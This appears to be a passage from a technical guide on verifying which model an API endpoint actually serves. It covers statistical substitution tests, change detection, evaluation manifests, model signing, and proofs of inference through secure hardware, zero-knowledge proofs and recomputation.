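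The 6.9% false-alarm rate from the previous section was the highest among honest endpoints for Gemma-4-31B-it with longer answers. In the other three conditions, no honest endpoint's rate exceeded 3.5%. The researchers then simulated partial substitution by mixing real answers from other models with answers from the intended one. With 200 requests and 10% of answers substituted, the test's power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and condition, and the median was 99%.

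Sending more requests usually helps, but the previous section's hardest case is an exception. These are the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B when another model answered 10% of the requests:

| Substitute and type of answer | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash, short | 53% | 83% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another host, short | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another host, longer | 41% | 69% | 93% |
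| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform, longer | 1% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the older release presumably produces almost no answers that are very improbable under the newer one, so the evaluator has almost nothing to count, no matter how many answers they collect.

The threshold also limits how small a share of substituted requests the test can detect. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7, so at least 8 of the 200 answers had to exceed 3. If 10% of the requests go to a substitute model, it writes about 20 answers, and roughly two in five of them have to exceed 3. If only 3% of the requests go to the substitute, it writes about six answers, and the test would usually miss even a completely different model.

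The results depend on the pool of configurations the evaluator accepts as legitimate. When the researchers removed repetition penalties from the pool, they got false alarms on the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. With the penalties included, they still flagged a host that adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. Those flags are false alarms only if the evaluation plan allows such a prompt. The pool also included 4-bit weights, and endpoints using them nearly always passed on short answers, so a pass doesn't confirm the precision of the weights.

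The evaluator needs the full weights to calculate the scores. With only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, the most that many APIs return, the test's power on longer answers from Qwen3.8-27B fell from 69% to 8%.

### Noticing a change from a single token

Evaluators without the weights can still check that the endpoint hasn't changed since they first used it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this with the prompt "x". They request one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, and repeat the request to average out the noise from batching. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in two periods, and m different tokens appear, the test statistic is

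S = (1/m) × Σ|āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

A permutation test again gives the p-value.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models, some of them nearly identical to the originals. They report the probability that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, where 50% is no better than guessing. It was 91.5% for log-probabilities, 87.8% for a set of 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for the MMD test. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14 for log-probabilities, $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the MMD test. The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but every method had more trouble detecting changes made with a LoRA adapter.

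Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. The researchers asked some providers about the earlier suspected changes, but two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. Without confirmation, outsiders can't tell whether a given change involved the weights or only the servers.

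*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for endpoints that don't return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned them. The test uses prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, noise in the arithmetic makes the endpoint return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the endpoint always returns the same token.

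To find such prompts, the evaluator sends many very short ones three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. On most endpoints, finding one takes fewer than 1,500 requests. The evaluator then picks five and samples each 50 times as a baseline, then three times at every later check.

Using several prompts matters because three samples can easily match by chance. If two tokens are equally likely, all three samples will be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, even though nothing has changed. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

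The method is nearly as sensitive as tracking log-probabilities, and hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $2.20 a year. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

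The first trial found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and the second found about 2.4. At those rates, a two-week evaluation would have roughly a 3% to 9% chance of overlapping with a suspected change.

If deterministic serving became common, most of these near-ties would stop producing different tokens, but evaluators could then simply compare the text. Neither method can show that an endpoint serves the right model, because if the wrong model has answered since the first check, nothing will appear to change.

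### Which test to use, and how often

The choice depends mainly on whether the evaluator has the weights and what the endpoint returns:

| Access | Before the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and log-probabilities | Compare log-probabilities with the local copy, 10 requests per prompt on each side; then *API-TAIL* with 200 requests | Log-probabilities, 10 requests an hour |
| Weights, text only | *API-TAIL* with 200 requests, or 400 if the likeliest substitute is a close relative | Near-tied tokens, 15 requests an hour; *API-TAIL* again at the end |
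| Log-probabilities, no weights | Compare log-probabilities with the official endpoint, 10 requests per prompt on each side | Log-probabilities, 10 requests an hour |
| Text only, no weights | MMD test against the official endpoint, 25 prompts with 10 answers each on both sides | Near-tied tokens, 15 requests an hour |

Cost is rarely an obstacle. An *API-TAIL* audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. When the official endpoint is the one under test, as with most closed models, the evaluator has no independent reference to compare it with and can only monitor it for changes.

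Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities the strongest evidence available without the host's cooperation, but found that they vary with the chip and the inference engine. The evaluator should therefore measure this variation on the local copy first, as in the earlier check for damaged weights.

With *API-TAIL*, the evaluator should take the pool of legitimate configurations from the written plan. If the plan fixes the temperature and precision, and the host claims to honour them, the pool can leave out other values. This may lower the threshold, and it makes a host that ignores the settings more likely to fail.

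It also helps to measure the test's power before relying on a pass. The evaluator can replace 10% of the local copy's answers with answers from the most likely substitute, such as the previous release, and run the test on many of these mixtures. If the test flags only a third of them, a pass from the real endpoint is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues also warn that passing the MMD test doesn't certify an endpoint, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

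Hourly checks need a lower false-alarm rate per check than a single check does. At a rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 24 independent checks is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. A rate of 0.2% reduces the daily chance to about 5%.

The checks should go through the same gateway, account and region as the test items, and at the same times, since a host may divert requests only when it is busy. If a check fails, the evaluator should pause the run and test again with a second method. If that also fails, the answers collected since the last successful check are in doubt. The evaluator should also rerun a sample of older items, because a slow drift or a small share of diverted requests could have begun before that check without being detected. A host can also offer proof from secure hardware, which doesn't depend on how similar the two models' answers are.

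## Writing a record that ties a result to a model

Readers can use the hashes, request logs and endpoint tests from the earlier sections only if the evaluators publish them with the score. Most published results include much less. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies from November 2022 to December 2024. All of them named their model, but only 27.6% gave its exact version and 35.8% gave the date of access. The share that gave the version hardly changed after a reporting checklist for medical studies of language models came out in July 2024 (26.6% before, 28.7% after).

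Dates are also rare elsewhere. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found the date of evaluation in only 18.4% of 4,757 papers, about half of them medical. They contrast this with an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical studies in leading journals, where 96.9% gave a model version and 50.9% gave a date. The gap between 27.6% and 96.9% may be partly due to better journals and partly to how a version is defined, since one reviewer will accept "GPT-4" and another will insist on a dated name.

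Readers can't tell which version an alias such as gpt-4o referred to without the date of the test. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found several papers that reported results under an alias without giving the test date.

### The fields and the faults they expose

A manifest should let a stranger work out which system produced the answers, and notice if a second run used a different one. Suppose evaluators test how often a customer-service model refuses harmful requests. The model consists of the open weights of Qwen3-8B and a LoRA adapter called support-v2, and the evaluators run it on their own server. Their manifest might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

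| Field | Value in this run | Fault that a wrong value would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | SHA-256 8a41… | Another checkpoint, or overwritten files |
| Repository revision | 5c1e… | A newer upload under the same name |
| Adapter | SHA-256 c07d… | A missing adapter, or another one with the same name |
| Tokenizer | SHA-256 31fe… | The right weights with the wrong tokens |
| Chat template | SHA-256 b962… | A different layout for the conversation |
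| System prompt | SHA-256 e3b0c442… | Added or forgotten instructions |
| Finished prompts | SHA-256 70d3…, date set to 2 November 2026 | Any other change to the text the model read |
| Provider and address | Own server, port 8000 | A stub, a reseller or a leftover test server |
| Requested name | support-v2 | A mistake in the settings |
| Served name | support-v2 in 500 of 500 responses | A moved alias or a fallback |
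| Precision and decoding | 16-bit, temperature 0, at most 2,048 tokens, timeout 600 seconds | A quantized copy or cut-off answers |
| Safeguards | None | A filter that replied in the model's place |
| Harness | Commit 4be2…, no uncommitted changes | Different prompts or scoring code |
| Cache | Off | Answers from an earlier checkpoint |
| Start and finish | 2 November 2026, 09:10 to 09:52 UTC | A run that overlapped an update or outage |
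| Request IDs | 500, in a separate file with its own hash | Skipped or repeated requests |

The *chat template* is code, supplied with the model, that arranges the system prompt and messages into the text the model reads. The system prompt's hash begins with e3b0c442, as the SHA-256 hash of an empty text always does, so this run had no system prompt. Readers can use the hash of a longer prompt to confirm a text they already have, but they can't recover the text from it. Evaluators should publish the prompt itself unless they have a reason to keep it private.

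Zhang and colleagues found projects that used shadow APIs. The code in these projects kept the official model name but replaced the official provider's address with a reseller's, so only the address would reveal the reseller.

The harness can affect the score as much as the model does. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model. The scores, 63.7 and 48.8, differed because they came from different harnesses.

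The manifest should also record the timeout. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had described models from DeepSeek and Zhipu as inaccessible. The more likely cause was the researchers' own software, which stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged a connection failure. Models that reason at length before answering often need longer.

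### A prompt that changes every day

Hashing the chat template is not enough, because many templates insert today's date into the system prompt. The prompt then changes each day while the template's hash stays the same. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured the effect on six open models and four benchmarks in *The Date You Didn't Set*. They held everything else constant and had the models always pick the most likely token, so repeating a run with the same date reproduced it exactly.

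Changing the date from one random day to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of the questions between right and wrong. Most of the switches cancelled out, so the median change in accuracy was only 2.3 points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of the questions, about as many as changing the batch size did.

The effect was much larger when the researchers included the dates that most changed each model's output. On a test of instruction following, gpt-oss-20B scored 49.0% with one date and 72.9% with another. On Llama-3.2-3B, between 15% and 32% of the jailbreaks that had worked stopped working when the date changed.

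None of the 11 harnesses and leaderboards that Zahran and colleagues checked sets a fixed date in the prompt by default. Evaluators should set one themselves and hash the finished prompts as well as the template. If the template, system prompt and harness match but the finished prompts don't, the date is the first thing to check.

### Replacing one adapter

Suppose a colleague retrains the adapter, saves it under the same name and repeats the test two days later with the same prompt date. The refusal rate falls from 96% to 91%. A program that compares the two manifests would report:

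| Comparison | First run | Second run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested name | support-v2 | support-v2 | Match |
| Served name | support-v2 | support-v2 | Match |
| Base weights | 8a41… | 8a41… | Match |
| Adapter | c07d… | 19ab… | **Mismatch** |
| Finished prompts | 70d3… | 70d3… | Match |
| Harness | 4be2… | 4be2… | Match |

If the evaluators had recorded only names, both results would appear to describe the same model. The drop is about three times its standard error of 1.6 points, so they could not easily dismiss it as chance, but they would have no record of its cause. With the hashes, they can identify the adapter as the likely cause.

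A hash mismatch doesn't show how much the model changed. Some file formats store notes alongside the weights, so editing a note changes the hash but not the model's behavior. Evaluators can compare the weights directly to check whether they changed. They should also hash the adapter before merging it into the base weights. After the merge, they can hash only the combined files, so a mismatch wouldn't show which part had changed.

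### Signing the list of files

Someone who replaces a file on a website can often replace the published hash too. A *digital signature* guards against this. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed a particular text, and the check fails if the text has changed at all.

To sign a model, the developer doesn't need to sign each file separately:

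1. The developer hashes every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. The signing software lists each file's path and hash.
3. The developer signs the list.
4. Before loading the model, the user checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, from the Open Source Security Foundation, standardises this procedure for models of any format or size. OpenSSF describes a single signature that covers the whole list and is stored in a separate file. This also ties the files together, so the weights from one release combined with the tokenizer from another would fail the check even though both files are genuine.

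Keeping a private key safe for years is difficult. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this problem by letting developers sign in with an ordinary account. It issues a certificate valid for a few minutes and records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the model-signing tool in 2025, shows that users must specify whose signature they expect. Otherwise, a file with an attacker's valid signature would pass verification. The tool's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, also describes signing with ordinary keys, certificates and hardware devices.

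A signature no longer matches once someone changes the files. An 8-bit copy of signed weights has different hashes, and so does a model with an adapter merged into it. Whoever makes the new version has to sign it and record which original it came from.

### in-toto statements and bills of materials

A signature can also cover claims about a model. *in-toto* is a format for such claims. Each in-toto statement has a *subject*, which lists files and their hashes, and a *predicate*, which contains the claim about them. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the signing tool's GitHub page, ralphbean explains that OMS signatures already use this format. An account of how the developer built the model and a list of the model's components can use it too.

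An evaluator could record a test result in the same format, with the hashes of the weights and adapter as the subject and the manifest and score as the predicate. The in-toto framework already defines a predicate for test results. Readers could then search by hash and find every signed evaluation of those exact files, even if the evaluators had used different names for the model.

A *bill of materials* lists a product's components, and the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover machine learning. CycloneDX added a component type for models in 2023, with file hashes and a model card that can include test scores. SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024, with fields for training settings, metrics and limitations. Companies use bills of materials to find which of their products contain a given component, such as one with a newly discovered security flaw. An evaluator can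 use one to check whether a product contains the weights they tested. But a bill of materials describes what the developer shipped, so it can't show which model answered a request on 2 November.

Model signing likewise mainly protects files on their way to the user. OpenSSF explains that the team that trains a model usually doesn't deploy it. HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on the signing tool, says two large model catalogues, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, are adopting OMS. *signing ml artifacts*, a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends the tool to organisations in general. The paper expects support for signed accounts of a model's origin only in future releases.

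### What evaluation software already records

Inspect records most of the manifest automatically. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, it saves the model's name and settings, any address that replaced the provider's usual one, the versions of the installed packages, and the Git commit, which identifies a saved version of the code. It also records whether the code had uncommitted changes. If it did, evaluators need to save those changes too, because the commit doesn't include them. When someone uses Inspect's controls to change a setting during a run, the log includes the new value, the time and the person responsible. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists a field that shows, for each call to a model, whether the answer came from the cache.

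The part of Inspect's log that identifies the model has no field for a hash of the weights, so evaluators have to add the hash to the general metadata. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for errors and the first few calls to each model. Evaluators can keep all of them by turning on *log_model_api* before the run.

Each harness has its own log format, which makes results hard to compare. Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues, provides a common format and a public database that covered 22,235 models by May 2026. Its software converts logs from Inspect, lm-eval and Stanford's HELM. It can also make a model's name more precise. If an Inspect log lists only "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" but the responses contain the dated name, the converted record lists "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18".

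The format accepts incomplete records because strict requirements would exclude many existing results. A record must identify the model and give its own creation date, but the run date, provider and decoding settings are optional. The platform that served the model is missing or unknown for about 99% of the runs in the database. This is probably due more to poor reporting in papers than to a fault in the format, since 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers.

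Every Eval Ever also assumes that a single model answered. When a reviewer asked about routers, EvalEval replied in its *Review summary* that support for several models would come later. For now, if Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests to Fable 5, the evaluators would have to explain this in the optional details. The conversion from Inspect could make the problem worse if it took the model's name from one of Opus 4.8's answers.

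The most useful part of such a record may be the individual answers. Batzner and colleagues reran several HELM tests and compared their answers with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official answers from Pythia, a family of small open models, were empty and scored zero. The same models wrote answers when the researchers ran them locally, and their scores were low but above zero. Readers who saw only the official score would have concluded that Pythia was bad at the test.

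### What a manifest can't establish

Evaluators can't hash the weights, tokenizer or chat template of a closed model, so they depend on the version name. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) lists dated versions for the OpenAI models in its experiments, but reports that Anthropic and Google offered none for the models it used in April and May 2026. A name without a date may still refer to fixed weights, but outsiders can't confirm this.

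Using a dated name also means trusting the provider not to change the model. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a dated model's outputs, but Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues point out in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) that nobody has shown how well it keeps this promise. They tried to reproduce 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI's models and had published code or data. Only five had complete, working materials, and the researchers could not fully reproduce any of those.

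A hash of the weights, supplied by the developer, would help tie a result to a model. Outsiders couldn't check the hash, but an auditor with access to the weights could, so a developer that quietly changed the weights would risk discovery.

Even an excellent manifest doesn't let anyone rerun a model that the provider has withdrawn. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical papers. In 42% of cases, the provider had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that ten of its fifteen models disappeared within about two months of the measurements. It advises treating the raw answers as the main product of the evaluation, so that others can at least rescore them after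 the model has gone. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open models for work that others must be able to repeat, with a copy of the weights in a permanent archive.

A manifest records only what the operator believed. A signature shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. Evaluators can prevent many honest mistakes by having software fill in the fields from the running system. The software can take the served name from each response, the address from the request as sent, and the hashes from the files as the server opens them. A colleague can then try to repeat part of the run from the manifest alone, which quickly reveals missing fields. But an operator who wants to mislead readers can still sign a false manifest.

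The signed file on disk may also differ from the model in memory. A signature check would have missed the Nemotron-H bug, for example. Evaluators who run the model on their own machines can look for such differences by checking the weights in memory and the log-probabilities, as described earlier. If they add the log-probabilities of the fixed texts to the manifest, anyone with the same weights can repeat the log-probability check.

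A remote host could pass that last check by running the right model for the fixed texts and another for the test. Careful procedures can catch mistakes, but they can't rule out deception by whoever controls the machine. To rule that out, evaluators and readers need an attestation, a signed statement of which software or weights the machine ran that others can check.

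## Proving which model ran with secure hardware or cryptography

A provider can prove which model it ran without handing over the weights. It can use secure hardware, which signs a statement of what it loaded, or attach a cryptographic proof to each reply. It can also let someone it trusts regenerate a sample of the answers. These methods can expose a substitute model even when its text is too similar to the intended model's for a statistical test to tell them apart.

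### From the chip to the evaluator

Secure hardware contains an *enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what runs there. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a model server from a protected virtual machine on the main processor and an Nvidia GPU that communicates with it over an encrypted channel:

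1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system, the start-up files and the start-up command.
2. A program among the start-up files hashes the disk, which holds the inference software, and checks the result against a value in the start-up command. Anyone who alters the software must also alter the command, which changes the processor's measurement.
3. The inference software hashes the weights as it loads them and checks that the model's name still goes with the same hash.
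4. The software creates a pair of keys, and the private one never leaves the enclave.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurements and the public key. The signing key is a secret inside the chip, and the manufacturer's certificate lets anyone trace the signature to a genuine chip.
6. The evaluator checks the signature, compares the measurements with the expected values, and sends the prompts over a connection that only the holder of the private key can decrypt.

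The last step ties the report to the session. Without it, a provider could show a genuine report from one server and answer from another. The evaluator should also send a new random number for the enclave to include in the report, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.

The evaluator needs to know which measurements to expect. This requires the inference software to be open source, because the evaluator can't tell what an unknown program does from its hash. The weights can stay private. The evaluator can compute an open model's expected hash from the published files, whereas a closed model's hash can only show that two servers loaded the same weights, though this is often what the evaluator needs to know. If UK AISI had recorded the hash of the "representative launch checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, customers with an attested endpoint could have checked whether they were getting the model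 UK AISI tested.

A correct attestation report, like a signature on the files, can't reveal whether the software damaged the weights while loading them, so evaluators still need to compare log-probabilities with those from a known-good run.

### What secure hardware costs

Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one H100 GPU with and without the protection:

| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, unprotected | Tokens per second, protected | Loss |
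|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

The wait for the first token grew by 6 to 11 milliseconds. Providers usually serve many customers at once, so the 3% loss is closer to what they would see. The model fit on a single GPU, so these numbers may not hold for models that need several.

Song, an independent researcher, points out in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) that this protection ties the provider to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. It also replaces trust in the provider with trust in the manufacturer's keys and firmware. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on secure hardware, and Nvidia's H100 whitepaper lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

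### Running the whole evaluation in an enclave

An enclave can also run the test itself, so a developer and an evaluator can use a private benchmark without showing each other the weights or the questions. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), each side encrypts its files with a key that only the enclave can recover. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and publishes the score with a signed statement containing the hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions.

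When the provider later serves the model, a second enclave loads the weights and compares their hash with the one in the published result. If the hashes differ, the enclave stops; otherwise, it signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit score. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this also prevents honest mistakes, such as mixing up two results or deploying the wrong version.

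Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU server. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but by its own prices that is the figure for an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61). Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to reduce the overhead to about 5 times, and measurements by Cai and colleagues suggest it could be much smaller than that.

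Limited memory also forced Schnabl and colleagues to use a 4-bit copy of the weights. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the 16-bit model on the GPU server scored 58.9%. The enclave can make the 4-bit copy itself and sign a statement linking the copy's hash to the original's. They argue that a developer could then deploy the full model and present the audit of the copy as a valid approximation. But the statement proves only that the copy came from the original, and the 7.5-point gap is a good reason to test the full model directly.

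Earlier work is less complete. Schnabl and colleagues say the nonprofit OpenMined used enclaves for evaluation in 2023, but that its approach wasn't general or reproducible. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a scheme in which a security chip measures each stage of a server's start-up and another server releases decryption keys only if the measurements match. They called it "just a sketch". In ordinary commercial use, noze finds that the best evidence a company can show an auditor is still a log, and that Amazon Bedrock doesn't keep one unless the customer turns logging on.

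### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. For each reply, it then proves that

y = F(W, x, r),

where W is the committed weights, x the prompt, r the random seed used to pick tokens, y the reply and F the model's computation. The proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of this statement.

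The evaluator can check the proof with much less work than running the model. Freivalds' algorithm, a simple test for matrix multiplication, shows how. Suppose a server has to multiply the matrix M, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), by the vector x = (4, 5). The right answer is (13, 19), but the server returns (13, 20). The checker picks random numbers, say 3 and 7, and combines the rows of M with them to get 3 × (2, 1) + 7 × (1, 3) = (13, 24). Multiplying this by x gives 13 × 4 + 24 × 5 = 172. Combining the server's answer with the same numbers gives 3 × 13 + 7 × 20 = 179, which doesn't match 172, so the answer is wrong.

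If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p and the checker draws the random numbers from 0 to p − 1, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/p. Some current systems use a prime of about 2.1 billion.

A full proof extends this idea to every step of the model. The provider commits to all the intermediate results, and a hash of those commitments supplies the random numbers, so the provider can't adjust the results after seeing which combination it must satisfy. For steps that aren't multiplications, such as converting scores into probabilities, the proof shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

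These proofs require exact arithmetic, but servers normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies with the batch. Most systems therefore prove an integer version of the model, which sometimes produces different text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the 16-bit model at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. Evaluators who want such a proof should name the integer version as the intended model and test it.

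### How fast the proofs have become

As late as 2025, Schnabl and colleagues dismissed zero-knowledge proofs as orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware, citing a 2024 system for verifiable evaluations by South and colleagues. zkLLM, another 2024 system, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, according to *DiFR* (2025). *DiFR* assumes one pass per token and estimates that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. This estimate is probably far too high, because a prover can wait until the answer is complete and then check all its tokens in one pass, as Sable does.

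Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare and released that November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token:

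- One H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.
- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, once, and covers about 16 million requests.

FlashProve takes about nine seconds, while the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

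The speed of 110 tokens per second includes the tokens of the prompt. Solberg explains that under FlashProve's default policy, each proof covers only one new token, the most likely one after a text of 1,024 tokens. FlashProve reaches full speed by working on 24 texts at once, and then averages about 9.3 seconds per proof. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer token by token would take about 78 minutes and produce 9.4 GB of proofs.

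The default policy suits a multiple-choice test, where the answer is one letter. One H100 could prove all 14,042 MMLU answers in about 36 hours, if every prompt fitted. For longer answers, an optional policy checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but doesn't require each token to be the most likely one. FlashProve also doesn't check the random sampling of tokens, and a truncated reply still passes as a shorter one. This matters to evaluators because truncated answers caused the lowest scores in the *Endpoint Accuracy Index*.

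Anthropic's team wrote computer-checked proofs of the main security guarantees, covering the protocol and a slow reference program for checking replies. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the computer-checked protocol and the working code all match, and people still have to audit the program that generates the proofs.

Sable, from MoonMath.ai, covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and the point at which the model stops. For Qwen2.5-32B, one workstation GPU proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Proving the sequence took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It is also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore suitable only for open models, where anyone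 can recompute the commitment from the published files.

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a research workshop summary from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. But at FlashProve's current overhead, a provider would need about 72 GPUs to generate proofs for every GPU serving customers.

Evaluators need far fewer proofs than that. They can collect all the answers first, then pick 50 at random and ask for proofs of those. If another model wrote 8% of the answers, the sample has a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.92⁵⁰) of including at least one of them. With Sable, 50 proofs of 4,096 tokens would cost about $3.20. The provider must not learn the selection in advance, and evaluators should count a missing proof as a failed one.

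### Proving only part of the computation

Proofs are faster to produce when only a random part of the work is checked. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveal those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. But a path includes few of the network's values, so the check could miss a small alteration elsewhere.

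Song uses random checks to avoid the integer version altogether. The model runs normally, in floating point, and the provider later proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation were correct within rounding error. If a share σ of the work is wrong, k random checks catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

With σ = 50% and k = 105 checks, the chance of escaping detection is 0.5¹⁰⁵, so small that a provider could try 2⁶⁴ variations and still almost certainly fail. Catching σ = 10% as reliably takes 691 checks. Song's system runs these checks on three separate parts of the work, so the totals are 315 and 2,073 checks.

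At the default setting of 50%, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song argues that this rarely matters, because a provider that routes a request to a cheaper model gets all of that reply's computation wrong. Most accidental substitutions also make the whole computation wrong. The system is still at an early stage. Song took 450 seconds to prove each reply from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and had only begun to apply the method to larger models.

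For open weights, the evaluator can do some of the computation. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the Llama model of that name, the host performs the large matrix multiplications and sends the results to the evaluator's computer, which checks them with a faster relative of Freivalds' algorithm and computes the remaining steps itself. A laptop without a separate GPU could check Llama 4 at 7 to 15 tokens per second, with almost no extra work for the host, though Merbaum and colleagues used a fast connection of 1 gigabit per second. The host also has to run their software, so the method doesn't work with ordinary endpoints.

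### Rerunning a sample of the answers

Recomputation is simpler. A verifier who has the weights feeds the prompt and the provider's answer through the model and checks whether the internal values or the chosen tokens match the provider's. The verifier can process the whole answer in one pass, which is much faster than generating it one token at a time.

*TOPLOC* (2025) compares *activations*, the numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 activations per token, which would take 8,192 bytes to store. The provider therefore keeps only the 128 largest of the 131,072 activations for every 32 tokens, encoded as a polynomial with 128 coefficients. The verifier recomputes the activations and accepts small differences, because rounding varies across hardware even when the provider runs the right model. *TOPLOC* works with any model, while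 an earlier method, SVIP, requires a separate detector trained for each one.

Matching activations don't fully prove which model wrote the answer. A dishonest provider could write it with a cheaper model, then run the right model over the finished text to produce matching activations. An accidental substitution would not include this second step, so the check would detect it.

Token-DiFR, one of the two methods in *DiFR*, checks the choice of tokens, so it also covers this case. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed. Suppose the intended model gives the next token a 50% chance of being "yes", 30% "no" and 20% "maybe". The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "yes" below 0.5, "no" from 0.5 to 0.8 and "maybe" above that. If the seed produces 0.62, the token must be "no". A rounding error that moves the first boundary to 0.501 doesn't change this, but a different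 model that gives "yes" a 65% chance would pick "yes".

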